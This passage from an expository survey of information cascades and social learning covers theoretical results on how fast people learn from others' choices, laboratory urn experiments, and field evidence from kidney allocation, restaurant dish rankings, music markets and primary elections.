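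Very strong signals can reverse this comparison. When someone sees a long run of identical choices and breaks with it, others learn that she must have had unusually good evidence, which they couldn't infer if she had chosen without seeing the run. Noguchi and colleagues consider a case in which some signals are conclusive and the rest are ordinary. As conclusive signals become more common, it is best to prevent fewer people from seeing earlier choices, until eventually everyone should see all of them. More generally, they prove that any pattern of connections among the earlier people can be best for some combination of signals and starting beliefs, provided that the last person sees them all.

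Sato and Shimizu (2025), in *Value of History in Social Learning*, find that a record of past choices is most valuable when each signal is either conclusive or uninformative. If half of all people get a conclusive signal and the other half get an uninformative one, the tenth person in a queue fails to learn the answer only when all ten signals are uninformative, which happens in about one queue in a thousand.

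People may also learn more if they can act repeatedly. Mossel and Sly (2012), in *Asymptotic Learning on Bayesian Social Networks*, consider people who each receive one signal at the start and then keep choosing while they watch their neighbours. If observation is mutual and signal strength has a continuous distribution, the population learns the truth as it grows. The second condition excludes the two-valued signals of the running example.

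### How long learning takes

Even when people are certain to reach the truth eventually, they may get there extremely slowly, because the more confident they are in the crowd, the less each new follower reveals by joining it. In the unbounded example, one person in fifty has a signal that would by itself make her at least 99 per cent sure. Yet starting from even odds, each adoption adds only 2 to the social odds, so they go from 1:1 to 3:1, 5:1 and 7:1, and reach 2,001:1 after a thousand adoptions. If people could see one another's signals, ten signals would typically produce odds of around 22,000:1.

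A wrong herd in this example is certain to end, and one rejection can end it. After a thousand adoptions, a single rejection lowers the social odds from 2,001:1 to just under 1:2. But that rejection may take a long time to come. If the option is worth 0, the probability that the first n people all adopt is about 1/(πn), which is 3 per cent for ten people and 0.03 per cent for a thousand. The average length of an initial run of mistakes is the sum of these probabilities over every n, which is infinite. The expected number of wrong choices is therefore also infinite, even though the number in any actual queue is finite.

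Rosenberg and Vieille (2019), in *On the Efficiency of Social Learning*, found the general condition for the expected number of mistakes to be finite. Let F(x) be the probability that a person's own signal gives her a belief of x or less. For signals that treat the two states symmetrically, the condition is that

∫₀¹ dx / F(x) is finite.

The term 1/F(x) is the average number of people who must arrive before one has a signal that strong, so the integral is finite only if very strong signals are common enough. Brandl and colleagues restate this condition for signals where F(x) is roughly proportional to x^α when x is near zero. The expected number of mistakes is then finite if α is below 1 and infinite otherwise. In the unbounded example, α is exactly 1, the smallest value for which this number is infinite. Rosenberg and Vieille note that it is also infinite in many other cases of interest.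 They also prove that seeing the whole record of choices is no more efficient by this standard than seeing only the previous one.

Hann-Caruthers, Martynov and Tamuz (2017), in *The Speed of Sequential Asymptotic Learning*, compare learning from actions with learning from signals. When people can see all past signals, the logarithm of the social odds grows in proportion to the number of people. When they see only actions, it always grows more slowly, although for some signals it comes arbitrarily close to proportional growth.

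When signals follow a bell curve, people learn much more slowly from others' actions than they would from others' signals. Suppose signals are centred on 1 if the option is good and on −1 if it is bad, with a standard deviation of 2. About 69 per cent of them point the right way, similar to the running example. Hann-Caruthers and colleagues prove that after t people the logarithm of the odds in favour of the truth is close to √(2 log t) for very large t. This formula gives odds of roughly 40:1 after a thousand people and 190:1 after a million. If signals were visible, typical odds would be 150:1 after ten people.

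The same researchers study the average time until nobody makes another mistake. For bell-curve signals, it is infinite. They show that it is finite when very strong signals are common enough, which disproved Peter Sørensen's conjecture that it is infinite for all unbounded signals. Long delays come from single runs of identical choices that nobody has strong enough evidence to break, not from people switching back and forth, because many reversals are very unlikely whatever the signals.

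A steady supply of new private signals doesn't remove the limit on how fast people learn. *The Social Learning Barrier* (Brandl, 2025) studies a network in which people choose repeatedly and each receives a fresh signal of limited strength every time. Someone alone would learn quickly, with a chance of error that falls exponentially. Brandl proves that the slowest learner's rate can never exceed a fixed limit, which depends on the quality of individual signals and not on the size or shape of the network. People must nearly always agree with their neighbours to avoid mistakes, but they can't pass on what they know without sometimes disagreeing. The limit holds for any strategies, so cooperation would not remove it.

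The table lists what happens under each assumption. Signals are bounded and there are two states unless it states otherwise.

| Assumption | Cascade | Herd | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A finite set of signals, two actions, everyone visible | Certain | Certain | Often wrong |
| Signals of continuously varying strength | Sometimes, otherwise a limit cascade | Certain | Can be wrong |
| Unbounded signals | Never | Certain | Right, but often very slowly |
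| Any number from 0 to 1, with small losses for near misses | Never | Choices converge | Right, as fast as with visible signals |
| The same range with a cap | Possible at the cap | Possible at the cap | Can be wrong |
| A few randomly chosen predecessors visible | Possible | Often none | Some errors persist |
| A random, ever smaller share of people see nobody | Among those who see others | None in the strict sense | Right, with ever rarer exceptions |
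| Results visible | Possible | Possible | A better option may go untried |
| People want different things | Not needed for learning to stop | Not guaranteed | May stay uncertain |

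## Whether people in experiments imitate as the model predicts

Economists have tested the cascade model mostly in laboratories, because an experimenter who hands out the private signals can tell when somebody has ignored one. The experiments have students decide in turn, with coloured balls as their private signals. The students do copy one another, but they need more evidence to do so than the model predicts, and in long sequences their cascades repeatedly break down.

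### The first experiment

Later experiments followed the design of Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt's *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997), in which 72 undergraduates at the University of Virginia played in 12 sessions of six. In half of the sessions, urn A held two light balls and one dark one, and urn B held two dark and one light. The throw of a die decided which urn was used, and the students had to guess which it was. In random order, each student drew one ball, looked at it in private, put it back and announced a guess to the group. After the sixth guess, the students learned the answer. A correct guess earned $2 and a wrong one nothing. Each session had 15 rounds.

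Each ball is a signal that is correct two thirds of the time. Suppose two students have guessed A and the third draws a dark ball. If their guesses mean that both drew light balls, the odds still favour A by 2:1. The third student then earns about 67 cents more on average by guessing A than by following her own ball.

In this design, cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the draws made one possible, and some settled on the wrong urn. At this signal precision, the model predicts that about one cascade in five will be wrong if indifferent people follow their own signals.

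Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues (2007), in *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, later sorted 45 of Anderson and Holt's rounds by what happened after one urn took a two-guess lead. In 64 per cent of the rounds, everyone after that guessed the leading urn, and in 27 per cent somebody guessed the other one. Students whose ball contradicted a cascade followed the ball more than a quarter of the time. Nearly 5 per cent of those whose ball agreed with the cascade guessed the other urn, apparently by mistake.

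Other laboratories found much the same. In *Information Cascades*, Hung and Plott (2001) ran 89 queues of ten people, and 62 per cent of the queues had a cascade that lasted to the end. They also saw substantial cascades when they paid people for agreeing with one another, although the payment gives people a second reason to conform.

### Counting, or using Bayes' rule

Students can choose this way without knowing Bayes' rule. With these urns, a student makes the same choice as a perfect Bayesian if she counts the light and dark balls she has seen or can infer, then picks the urn with more balls of whichever color is ahead.

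Anderson and Holt used different urns in their other six sessions to separate the two rules. Urn A held one dark ball and six light ones, and urn B held two dark and five light. Drawing a dark ball doubles the odds in favour of B, while drawing a light one multiplies the odds in favour of A by only 6/5. After three light balls and one dark, a student who counts would choose A, but Bayes' rule gives B a probability of 54 per cent.

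Anderson and Holt concluded that their subjects generally used information efficiently. In *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, Huck and Oechssler (1999) reexamined the 79 decisions in that experiment where counting and Bayes' rule pointed to different urns. Subjects followed Bayes' rule in 39 of them and counting in 40. A cruder rule, "follow your own signal", matched 52 of the 79 choices, including 21 of the 39 that agreed with Bayes' rule. Practice made little difference. In the nine sessions without extra public draws, 84 of 108 choices agreed with Bayes' rule in the first two rounds and 89 of 108 in the last two.

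Even the remaining Bayesian choices may have come from a shortcut. A student could compare the share of dark balls so far with one seventh and two sevenths and pick the urn with the closer share. In this experiment, this shortcut always gives the same answer as Bayes' rule. However, many of these decisions were close. In the example with three light balls and one dark, the wrong choice costs only about 15 cents on average, so the students had little reason to work out the answer carefully.

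Huck and Oechssler re-examined these data because of the results of their own experiment, which gave participants a stronger incentive to answer correctly. They had put a cascade problem in the final exam of an economics course that had covered Bayes' rule, and a correct answer was worth about 5 per cent of the course grade. Each of the 63 students received one of three versions. All three gave option A a starting probability of 0.49 and described earlier choices by people who had decided rationally.

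| Earlier choices | Precision of earlier signals | Student's own signal | Best choice | Students who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.9 | For A, precision 0.9 | B | 6 of 21 |
| A, A | 0.6 | For B, precision 0.65 | A | 7 of 21 |
| B, B, B, B | 0.6 | For A, precision 0.65 | A | 16 of 21 |

Most students got the last version right, probably because the best choice was also the one their own signal favoured. The reasoning looks harder than in the other two versions, because the student has to see that the second person would have chosen B with either signal, so the four choices contain only one person's evidence, which her own slightly better signal outweighs. Over all three versions, 29 of the 63 answers agreed with Bayes' rule and 45 with "follow your own signal". Only three students explained the reasoning correctly.

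The objection about counting is only a minor problem for the cascade model, because people who count also end up in cascades. Strong attachment to one's own signal is a more serious problem, since a person who always follows their own signal never joins a cascade.

### Longer queues

Six people are too few to show whether a cascade lasts, so Goeree and colleagues ran 322 queues of 20 or 40 students at Caltech and the University of California, Los Angeles, with signal precisions of 5/9 and 6/9. A correct guess paid $1 and a wrong one 10 cents. Under the 1992 model, nearly every queue should have entered a cascade within the first few guesses and stayed in it, but only 25 did.

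In the other 297, somebody broke the run, and a new one usually formed soon after. The queues of 40 with the weaker signals averaged 7.5 such runs, each lasting about two people beyond the point where the cascade should have begun. The published abstract calls cascades "ephemeral". Longer queues also had fewer unbroken cascades, although the model predicts that the chance of being in a cascade rises with every pair of guesses.

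About 84 per cent of the people who broke a run had drawn a ball that contradicted it, and those who guessed after them seem to have understood this. After a break, three quarters of the next guesses matched the guesser's own ball. The 1992 paper had assumed that later people would treat someone who broke a run as if she had conformed, but the subjects treated her choice as new information.

As a result, the groups kept learning. When a run on the right urn broke, the next run was on the wrong urn less than 6 per cent of the time, whereas a broken run on the wrong urn was followed by one on the right urn over 21 per cent of the time. Runs near the end of a queue were therefore right more often than runs near the start. This contradicts the model's prediction that a group stops learning after a few choices. However, wrong runs were far from certain to be corrected, and in two of the queues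 every guess was wrong.

Goeree and colleagues explain the cycles with quantal response equilibrium, a model in which people make mistakes, make fewer of them when mistakes cost more, and know this about one another. If b is a person's belief that A is right, then:

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(λ(1 − 2b)))

The number λ measures how carefully people choose. At 4.23, the value that fits the pooled data, someone who is two thirds sure of A chooses it about 80 per cent of the time, and someone who is 90 per cent sure chooses it about 97 per cent of the time. A person whose signal contradicts the crowd is less sure that the crowd is right than one whose signal agrees with it, so she chooses against the crowd more often. Each choice therefore reveals a little about the person's signal, and in this model the social belief converges to the truth.

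A model that allowed only for mistakes did not fit the data well enough, so Goeree and colleagues also let each person count her own signal as α signals. They estimated α at 2.46, which means people gave a ball they drew themselves about as much weight as two and a half balls drawn by others. Under other assumptions about how people reason, the estimate ranges from 1.8 to 2.6, still well above the value of 1 that would mean equal weight. Subjects in these experiments also favoured their own signal when the evidence was evenly balanced, with 85 per cent following it. The tie-breaking rule in the later survey is therefore closer to real behaviour than the coin flip of 1992.

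### How strong the evidence must be

In *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, Weizsäcker (2010) pooled 13 cascade experiments, with 2,813 participants and nearly 30,000 decisions. This was enough data to work out how often the signals of participants in similar situations had been wrong, without assuming that those who chose earlier had been rational. If a participant's own signal was wrong more than half the time in a given situation, the best choice was to follow the others.

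In those situations, people made the wrong choice more often than the right one. They earned on average 53 per cent of what they could have earned, hardly more than they would have by guessing. The average person gave up her own signal only when the odds that it was wrong were above 2:1, although she would have maximised her expected earnings by doing so at any odds above 1:1.

This threshold helps make sense of the long queues. The table gives the odds that a person's own signal is wrong when it contradicts two matching guesses, assuming both guesses reveal signals. The last row comes from one extra session that Goeree and colleagues ran with queues of 20.

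| Signal precision | Odds that the contrary signal is wrong | Queues | Queues with an unbroken cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5/9 | 1.25:1 | 172 | 3% |
| 2/3 | 2:1 | 150 | 13% |
| 3/4 | 3:1 | 30 | 93% |

In the cascade model, a third person should follow two others in all three cases. In the laboratory, cascades held only when the evidence was much stronger than 2:1. The pattern also fits quantal response equilibrium, in which people make more mistakes when a mistake lowers their expected payoff less, as it does when signals are weak. A single session is weak evidence for the last figure, but the difference is very large.

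Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2013) used more data and a different method, and found that people overweight their own signals by less than Weizsäcker had estimated. De Filippis and colleagues (2022) found that people overweight their own signal when it conflicts with what they have learned from others, but give it about the right weight when it agrees.

People also pay for private information they should do without. When signals cost money, the model predicts that Ann buys one and everybody else copies her. In the experiment reported in *Limited Depth of Reasoning and Failure of Cascade Formation in the Laboratory* (Kübler and Weizsäcker, 2004), subjects bought far too many signals, though they bought fewer once a run of identical choices had begun.

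Kübler and Weizsäcker attribute this to short chains of reasoning. To trust Ann's choice, Bob must believe that she bought a signal and used it. Carol must believe that Bob reasoned this way about Ann, and Dan must believe that Carol reasoned this way about Bob. The subjects' inferences became noisier with each step. They also seem to have overestimated how careless the people ahead of them were, which would have given them good reason to want signals of their own.

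People may follow their own signals because they overrate them or because they underrate everyone else. Goeree and colleagues tested both explanations together and found that, once they allowed for overweighting, subjects' beliefs about other people's carelessness were roughly correct. Huck and Oechssler told the students in their exam that everyone ahead of them had decided rationally, and most still preferred their own signal, which also suggests overweighting. A subject who cares about the people behind her may also follow her own signal to give them something to learn from.

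Experience with real markets seems to help somewhat. Alevy, Haigh and List (2007), in *Information Cascades*, had traders from the Chicago Board of Trade and a group of students play an urn game without a market price, and compared over 1,500 of their decisions. The traders were better at judging how much the earlier guesses revealed, and fewer of them ended up in wrong cascades. The students' choices depended on whether they were playing for gains or trying to avoid losses, but the traders' choices did not.

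### Why overconfidence can help the group

A person who overweights her own signal usually earns less, but others learn more from her choice. Suppose everyone in the running example, where signals have a precision of 0.7, counts their own signal as 2.46 signals, and everyone knows this. Two adoptions put the odds at about 5.4:1 in favor, but Carol still rejects if her own signal is bad, because she treats it as 8:1 evidence against. A cascade can then begin only when one side is three ahead, as with motivated reasoning.

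Carol is now right 70 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent if she had weighed the evidence correctly. But cascades are right 92.7 per cent of the time instead of 84.5, so the share of queues that settle on the wrong choice falls by half. If people counted their own signal as 4.5 signals, a cascade would need a lead of five and would be right 98.6 per cent of the time, though many more people would choose before it began. If they ignored other people's choices, each person would be right 70 per cent of the time, however long the queue.

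Bernardo and Welch explored this trade-off in *On the Evolution of Overconfidence and Entrepreneurs* (2001) to try to explain why overconfidence survives although it leads people into serious mistakes. In their model, overconfident entrepreneurs ignore the herd and act on their own information. They fail more often than other people, but their actions reveal what they know, so groups that include some of them make better decisions. The best proportion of entrepreneurs depends on group size, the degree of overconfidence and the accuracy of private signals. A large group gains more from each revealed signal because more people can use it.

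A few overconfident entrepreneurs can be enough to correct a mistaken cascade, just as a few people who see no earlier choices can be. If one person in ten always follows her own signal, about six of the next 200 people in an adopt cascade will reject if the option is good and about 14 if it is bad. Observers who know how common overconfidence is will abandon a bad option long before the 200th person. Bernardo and Welch assume that others understand that the entrepreneurs are following their own signals. If people misjudge how many of their neighbours think independently, the result can be very different.

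### Counting the same evidence many times

Eyster and Rabin's *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings* (2010) studies people who make the most extreme version of this mistake, assuming that every earlier choice reflects only the chooser's own signal. It places them in the most favourable setting possible, in which everyone announces exactly how likely they think the option is to be good. Rational people would learn from such announcements as fast as if all signals were public.

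Naive people do not imitate as the model predicts, because they treat each announcement as if it reflected only the speaker's own signal. Suppose Ann announces a probability based on her signal, and Bob combines it with his own. Carol then adds Ann's announcement, Bob's announcement and her own signal, so she counts Ann's signal twice. Dan counts it four times, once from Ann, once from Bob and twice from Carol. The number doubles with each later person, so the tenth person counts Ann's signal 256 times and their own once.

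In the next table, six of eight people have good signals. The naive column shows the number of good signals minus bad ones that each person believes she has evidence for, and the last column shows the correct difference.

| Person | Signal | Naive balance | Correct balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bad | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | Good | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Good | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | Bad | −2 | 0 |
| 5 | Good | −2 | 1 |
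| 6 | Good | −4 | 2 |
| 7 | Good | −8 | 3 |
| 8 | Good | −16 | 4 |

If each signal has a precision of 0.7, the eight together support odds of about 30:1 that the option is good. Yet the eighth person, whose own signal is good, believes the odds are about 770,000:1 against it. Each newcomer's good signal makes almost no difference, and her announcement adds to the apparent consensus.

When all signals are equally strong, Ann's signal decides the outcome unless every later signal contradicts it. Naive people in a long queue therefore end up nearly certain that they are right, but are wrong almost 30 per cent of the time. They would do better using only their own signals. If the penalty is the square of the error, someone who states a probability of 0.7 or 0.3 based on her own signal loses 0.21 on average, while someone who is always nearly certain and is wrong 30 per cent of the time loses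 about 0.30.

Naive people treat a thousand followers as a thousand pieces of evidence, so ordinary news won't change their minds. Cascades in the 1992 model, by contrast, are fragile, and one modest piece of news can end them.

Bohren (2016), in *Informational Herding with Model Misspecification*, found how large the mistake has to be. In the model, loners see only their own signals and others also learn from earlier choices, but people may be wrong about how common each type is. Suppose 10 per cent are loners, whose signals are right 70 per cent of the time, and everyone else has joined a herd of adopters. If the option is bad, 93 per cent of people adopt it. Someone who thinks that 80 per cent are loners would expect 76 per cent to adopt a good option and 44 per cent to adopt a bad one. She therefore takes a rate of 93 per cent as overwhelming evidence that the option is good, and grows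 more confident with each new adopter.

In this example, a wrong herd can become permanent if people think that more than about 15 per cent are loners. If they think that fewer than about 6 per cent are, they take each dissenter too seriously and lose confidence even in a correct herd, so behaviour never settles. If their estimate is between those figures, they learn the truth. Bohren proves more generally that people learn the truth if their beliefs about one another are close enough to correct, can settle permanently on a mistake if they greatly overestimate how much new information choices contain, and never settle if they greatly underestimate it.

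### Which error people make

Experiments find both errors, but in different settings. Angrisani, Guarino, Jehiel and Kitagawa (2021) asked people in a single queue to state what they thought a good was worth after seeing all earlier statements. This is close to Eyster and Rabin's setting, in which naive people would count the early signals many times over, but the participants did not do this. Their statements fitted a model in which people overrate their own signals, not one in which they neglect repetition.

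People do much worse when they should count some earlier choices negatively. Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2018) compared a queue in which people move one at a time with one in which four people move at once and see only the choices of earlier groups. In the second, a rational newcomer should sometimes anti-imitate in this way, because the four people in a group may all have drawn on the same earlier choices. *Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the subjects hardly ever did. On average, they would have earned more by ignoring everyone else and following their own signals.

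The two errors partly offset each other when people choose one at a time. If people give their own signals too much weight, their choices contain more new information than those of rational followers, so someone who takes the choices at face value makes a smaller mistake. When four people choose at once, their choices repeat too much of the same information for this to help.

Agranov and colleagues tested for harm from repetition in another way and found a benefit. In their game, groups of eight students guessed the colour of an urn 20 times, and each student got a new ball, with a precision of 0.6, after every guess. In one version everyone saw all the balls, and in another they also saw everyone's earlier guesses. A rational person could learn nothing new from the guesses, and a naive person might have counted the same balls twice. Yet the students who also saw the guesses were right about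 5 per cent more often.

The reason is that students were poor at working out what the balls showed. A person who tallied the colours would have been right 99 per cent of the time by the last round, and both groups fell well short of that. When the tally was close, 73 per cent of those who saw only balls chose the colour in the lead, compared with 79 per cent of those who also saw other students' guesses. When the tally was lopsided, students mostly ignored one another's guesses. Imitation let students benefit from other people's counting, a benefit the cascade model leaves out because it assumes everyone already reasons perfectly.

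In further versions, the students saw only their own balls, with or without the others' guesses. Seeing the guesses helped here too, but groups of eight did no better than groups of four, whereas larger groups did better when the balls were public. This fits the model's central claim that choices convey much less information than the signals behind them, even though the players in this game don't form a single queue and can change their minds. The benefit of imitation may depend on having enough people to imitate. In a similar game with pairs, Evdokimov and Garfagnini (2020) found no significant difference between those who saw each other's guesses and those who did not.

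### Whether laboratory cascades are fragile

In the model, a cascade should break as soon as someone has a much better signal that contradicts it, however long it has lasted. Ziegelmeyer, Koessler, Bracht and Winter (2010) tested this with two groups. Poorly informed subjects guessed one after another, and well-informed subjects then saw those guesses and made their own. The well-informed subjects had signals strong enough that they should always have followed them.

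The poorly informed subjects often formed cascades, roughly as predicted. But well-informed subjects whose signals contradicted a cascade guessed against the cascade only about a third of the time, and 15 per cent of the time after five or more identical guesses. Subjects' reported beliefs also grew stronger with each further guess in the same direction, whereas the model predicts no change.

Some of that growing confidence is reasonable, because people in real cascades sometimes act on their own information, so each guess still carries a little evidence. In Anderson and Holt's experiment, about a quarter of those with a contrary ball broke away from the cascade, as did about 5 per cent of those with a confirming one. At these rates, each further follower multiplies the odds in favour of the cascade by about 1.08, and it takes roughly nine followers to supply as much evidence as one ball.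 Three or four more identical guesses should therefore hardly change a well-informed person's mind, but the subjects seem to have given them far more weight.

Goeree and colleagues likewise found that a run became less likely to break the longer it lasted. The model's prediction of fragility is therefore wrong in two ways. Early in a queue, people with ordinary signals break cascades that the model predicts they will follow, and later, people with strong signals often follow cascades that it predicts they will break.

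## Evidence from medicine, shops, elections and animals

Outside the laboratory, researchers have no record of the private signals that a surgeon, a diner or a voter received, so it is much harder to show that someone ignored her own evidence. Even showing that people learn from one another is hard.

### Why similar choices prove little

Suppose the doctors in a town all start prescribing a new drug within a few months. They may be copying one another, but they may also have read the same journal, or have similar patients, or have had visits from the same salesman. Economists call this an identification problem, because several explanations predict the same data. This happened with the antibiotic tetracycline. A classic study from 1966 attributed its spread among doctors to social contagion. As Juanjuan Zhang (2009), in *The Sound of Silence*, recounts, a re-analysis in 2001 found that marketing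 had driven it instead. (This is not the Zhang who modelled strategic delay.)

Even after a study rules out shared influences, people could be making the same choices because they like to conform, because their payoffs depend on what others choose (a payoff externality), or because they notice an option more when others have chosen it. Cai, Chen and Fang (2007), in *Observational Learning*, add that most field studies don't distinguish between learning from other people's choices and learning through conversation. The cascade model covers only learning from choices.

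Some situations make it easier to tell these explanations apart. A known order of choice helps because later people can copy earlier ones but not the reverse. If chance decides who sees other people's choices, shared tastes can't explain why those who saw them behaved differently from those who didn't. If copying leaves the copier worse off, a payoff externality is unlikely to be the cause. A sudden reversal after minor news suggests that the old behaviour rested on little information.

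Researchers can also compare a choice that people still have to learn about with one they already understand. Cai and colleagues describe a study of pineapple farmers in Ghana who got information from other farmers. They moved towards the amount of fertiliser these contacts used when the contacts had a good harvest, and away from it after a bad one. They showed no such pattern with maize and cassava, which they had grown for years. Shared weather or soil would probably have affected those crops too. However, the farmers were learning from results as well as choices.

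Showing a cascade is harder still, because it takes evidence of what people would have done with the opposite private signal.

### The original examples

For their 1992 paper, Bikhchandani and colleagues looked for cases in which people chose in sequence, had some information of their own, and saw what others did without hearing why. They preferred cases without sanctions or payoff externalities that would push people towards the same choice, and wanted behaviour that varied from place to place for no good reason and changed easily. They offered the cases they found as illustrations.

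Tonsillectomy is their most detailed medical example. For decades, surgeons removed millions of children's tonsils more or less routinely. Most of the operations were unnecessary, and some children died. No controlled study had supported the practice, and a critical English panel called it a "routine prophylactic ritual for no particular reason and with no particular result". In 1938, some parts of England had half the national rate and others three times as much, and the only explanation anyone could find was that doctors' opinions differed. In the late 1960s and the 1970s, the operation was six times as common in New England as in Sweden.

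Surgeons in each region may have followed a few early colleagues, but such differences could be explained equally well if surgeons in different regions had trained under different teachers or persuaded one another to operate. The evidence doesn't show who operated first, what later surgeons knew about earlier decisions, or what they thought privately. The operation eventually became less common, but Bikhchandani and colleagues do not identify a small piece of news that started the decline. Tonsillectomy therefore shows that doctors can converge on a poor practice, but not why they did.

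Hybrid corn is better evidence of learning, though not of a cascade. Iowa farmers waited nine years on average before planting it, and the reason they gave most often for finally doing so was that their neighbours had. In a study of Colombian villages, about 80 per cent of the farmers questioned had fully adopted an innovation after seeing it on a neighbour's farm, and few had tried it on a small scale first. But farmers can see how a neighbour's crop is growing and ask about the yield, so they had better information than their neighbours' choices alone.

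The oat bran fad seems to have been fragile, as a cascade would be. It began when early reports indicated that oat bran lowered cholesterol, and it ended when a new study contradicted them. A later study found oat bran moderately effective. However, people who ignored their neighbours and followed the health news would have behaved the same way.

### Kidneys that other patients have refused

The American system for allocating kidneys from dead donors closely resembles the queue in the 1992 model. When a kidney becomes available, the system ranks compatible patients, mainly by waiting time and tissue match, and offers the kidney to each in turn until someone accepts. A patient who receives an offer knows that everyone ahead of her has refused. She doesn't know why, because confidentiality and the short time to decide leave little chance to ask. Fashion and social pressure are unlikely to affect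 her choice.

Zhang studied 9,384 decisions about 275 kidneys of blood type A in part of Texas. Patients accepted 2.9 per cent of offers, and the average kidney went to the 34th person in the queue.

One of the study's comparisons is weaker than it looks. In 58 cases, both kidneys came from the same donor and had the same recorded medical characteristics. Zhang split each pair, putting the kidney that was accepted earlier in the queue in one group and the other kidney in a second group. The average queue positions at acceptance were 30 and 45. But sorting the pairs this way creates a gap even if nobody learns from others. If every offer had an independent 2.9 per cent chance of acceptance, the two kidneys in a pair would go to patients about 34 places apart on average.

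A second comparison adjusts for the recorded characteristics of the patient and the kidney, including how long the kidney had been in cold storage. The odds of acceptance then fall by about 1.4 per cent with each earlier refusal, so 30 refusals lower them by about a third. This fall could still have another explanation, because some of the kidneys may have had problems that all the doctors knew about but that were missing from the data.

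Zhang tested this explanation by comparing two models. In the first, all patients share the hidden information, so it discourages the second patient as much as the thirtieth. In the second, each patient has a private signal, such as her doctor's opinion, and takes each earlier refusal as a sign that that patient's signal was probably poor, so doubts accumulate along the queue. The second model fits the data significantly better, although the test depends on assumptions about how quality and signals are distributed.

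In the fitted model, how much a refusal reveals about a kidney depends on who refuses it. About 11 per cent of patients in first place have a perfect tissue match, compared with 0.4 per cent of all patients, so a refusal there suggests that the kidney is poor. The next dozen or so patients have usually waited a long time and will probably be near the front for the next kidney too. They can wait for an ideal one, so their refusals reveal little. Refusals further back are more informative at first, because those patients are less choosy, but become less informative near the end, where patients refuse partly because others did.

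Zhang then used the model to simulate 10,000 kidneys and compared patients' decisions with the ones they would have made if they had known each kidney's true quality.

| What patients know besides their own signal | Right decisions | Wrong refusals | Wrong acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about earlier patients' decisions or signals | 88.2% | 3.9% | 7.9% |
| That earlier patients refused | 89.1% | 10.1% | 0.8% |
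| Earlier patients' signals | 97.3% | 1.3% | 1.4% |

Learning from earlier refusals leads patients to turn down many kidneys they should accept, but it also protects them from most of those they should refuse. Overall it helps them, raising their total expected benefit on Zhang's scale to 88.6, from 64.9 if they ignore the refusals. Knowing the signals behind the refusals would raise it to 102.2. Hiding the refusals would therefore get more kidneys used but leave patients worse off, while sharing the reasons would increase both kidney use and patients' benefit.

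These results are good evidence that people learn from choices alone, but they can't establish a cascade. Zhang assumes that signals follow a bell curve, which makes them unbounded and so rules out cascades. The sample also includes only kidneys that somebody eventually accepted. Nationally, more than one in ten kidneys from dead donors went unused after repeated refusals, and any lasting reject cascades would have occurred among those kidneys.

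### Popular dishes on the table

A kidney patient's place in the queue determines how many refusals she knows about, but Cai and colleagues randomly chose who saw other people's choices. In October 2006, they ran an experiment at nine Beijing branches of a Szechuan restaurant chain whose menu had about 60 hot dishes. At five branches, some tables had a plaque naming the branch's five best-selling dishes from the week before. At the other four, some tables had a plaque naming five "sample dishes". Three of these were the branch's best sellers, but the plaque did not identify them as popular. The remaining tables at all nine branches had no plaque.

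The experiment used the second plaque to measure salience, the effect of drawing attention to a dish. If customers ordered more of the dishes on the first plaque only because they noticed them, the second plaque should have increased orders about as much.

At tables without a plaque, a given top-five dish appeared on about 16 per cent of bills. The ranking raised this by about 2 percentage points, a relative increase of 13 per cent. When the researchers also allowed for differences between the tables in the week before the experiment, the increase was about 3 points, or 18 per cent. In the published version, Cai, Chen and Fang (2009) put the relative increase at 13 to 20 per cent.

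The sample dishes gained a statistically insignificant 0.8 points in the first of these comparisons, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect nearly as large as the ranking's. The difference is clearer in the comparison that uses the earlier week, where the ranking added about 3 points and the sample dishes only 0.2.

Social pressure is an unlikely explanation, because the ranking described what strangers had ordered the week before. If customers were learning from the ranking, it should have affected regulars less. It did, but the effect on people who had visited the chain at least six times was only 0.4 points smaller. Customers who saw the ranking were also eight or nine percentage points more likely to say they were very satisfied. They may have eaten better food or just found it easier to choose.

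The diners learned from other people's choices, but there is no sign of a cascade. Even with the ranking on the table, any given dish on it appeared on only about one bill in five. The first ranking was also more informative than a record of choices made in a cascade, because the customers it counted had chosen without seeing a ranking. The chain kept the displays after the experiment, so later rankings would have counted customers who had followed earlier ones.

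### One set of songs, eight histories

A popularity list can turn small early differences into large ones when it influences the choices it records. This is difficult to show in an ordinary market, because nobody can rerun history to see whether the same song would become a hit again. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) therefore ran several separate versions of a music market at once.

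A total of 14,341 people, recruited mostly through a website for teenagers, took part in two experiments with 48 songs by unknown bands. They chose which songs to listen to, rated them and could then download them. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. In each experiment, the others belonged to one of eight separate "worlds" and could also see how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every world began with no downloads.

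Downloads were more concentrated on a few songs in all eight worlds than among people who chose independently. A song's share of downloads also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Songs that did best among independent listeners rarely did very badly in the worlds, and those that did worst rarely did very well, but almost any other result was possible. Inequality and unpredictability both increased in the second experiment, which listed songs by popularity instead of placing them at random.

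This is strong evidence that the outcome can depend on early choices, as it does in the cascade model when the same signals arrive in a different order. It is weaker evidence that people learned about the songs from others' choices, because a song at the top of a list is easier to find and teenagers may want to know the music that others like. People also heard a song before they could download it, so they had good evidence of whether they liked it and, since tastes differ, less reason to rely on others' choices. Salganik and colleagues call the result reminiscent of information cascades but not identical to them.

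A later experiment, *Leading the Herd Astray*, tested whether false popularity could become real in an online music market with 12,207 participants. Some of them saw download counts that reversed the songs' true popularity. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the reversal did not hold for the market as a whole. Because the counts were false, the songs' real appeal can't explain why people followed them. But this experiment, like the first one, can't show whether people treated the counts as information about quality or followed them for another reason.

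### Early states and later voters

American presidential primaries are spread over several months, so voters in later states know how earlier states voted. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention Jimmy Carter, a little-known candidate in 1976 who concentrated on Iowa and gained an important early success there. Later voters may have taken this success as evidence that he was a good candidate. They may also have wanted to back someone who could win, which is a payoff externality.

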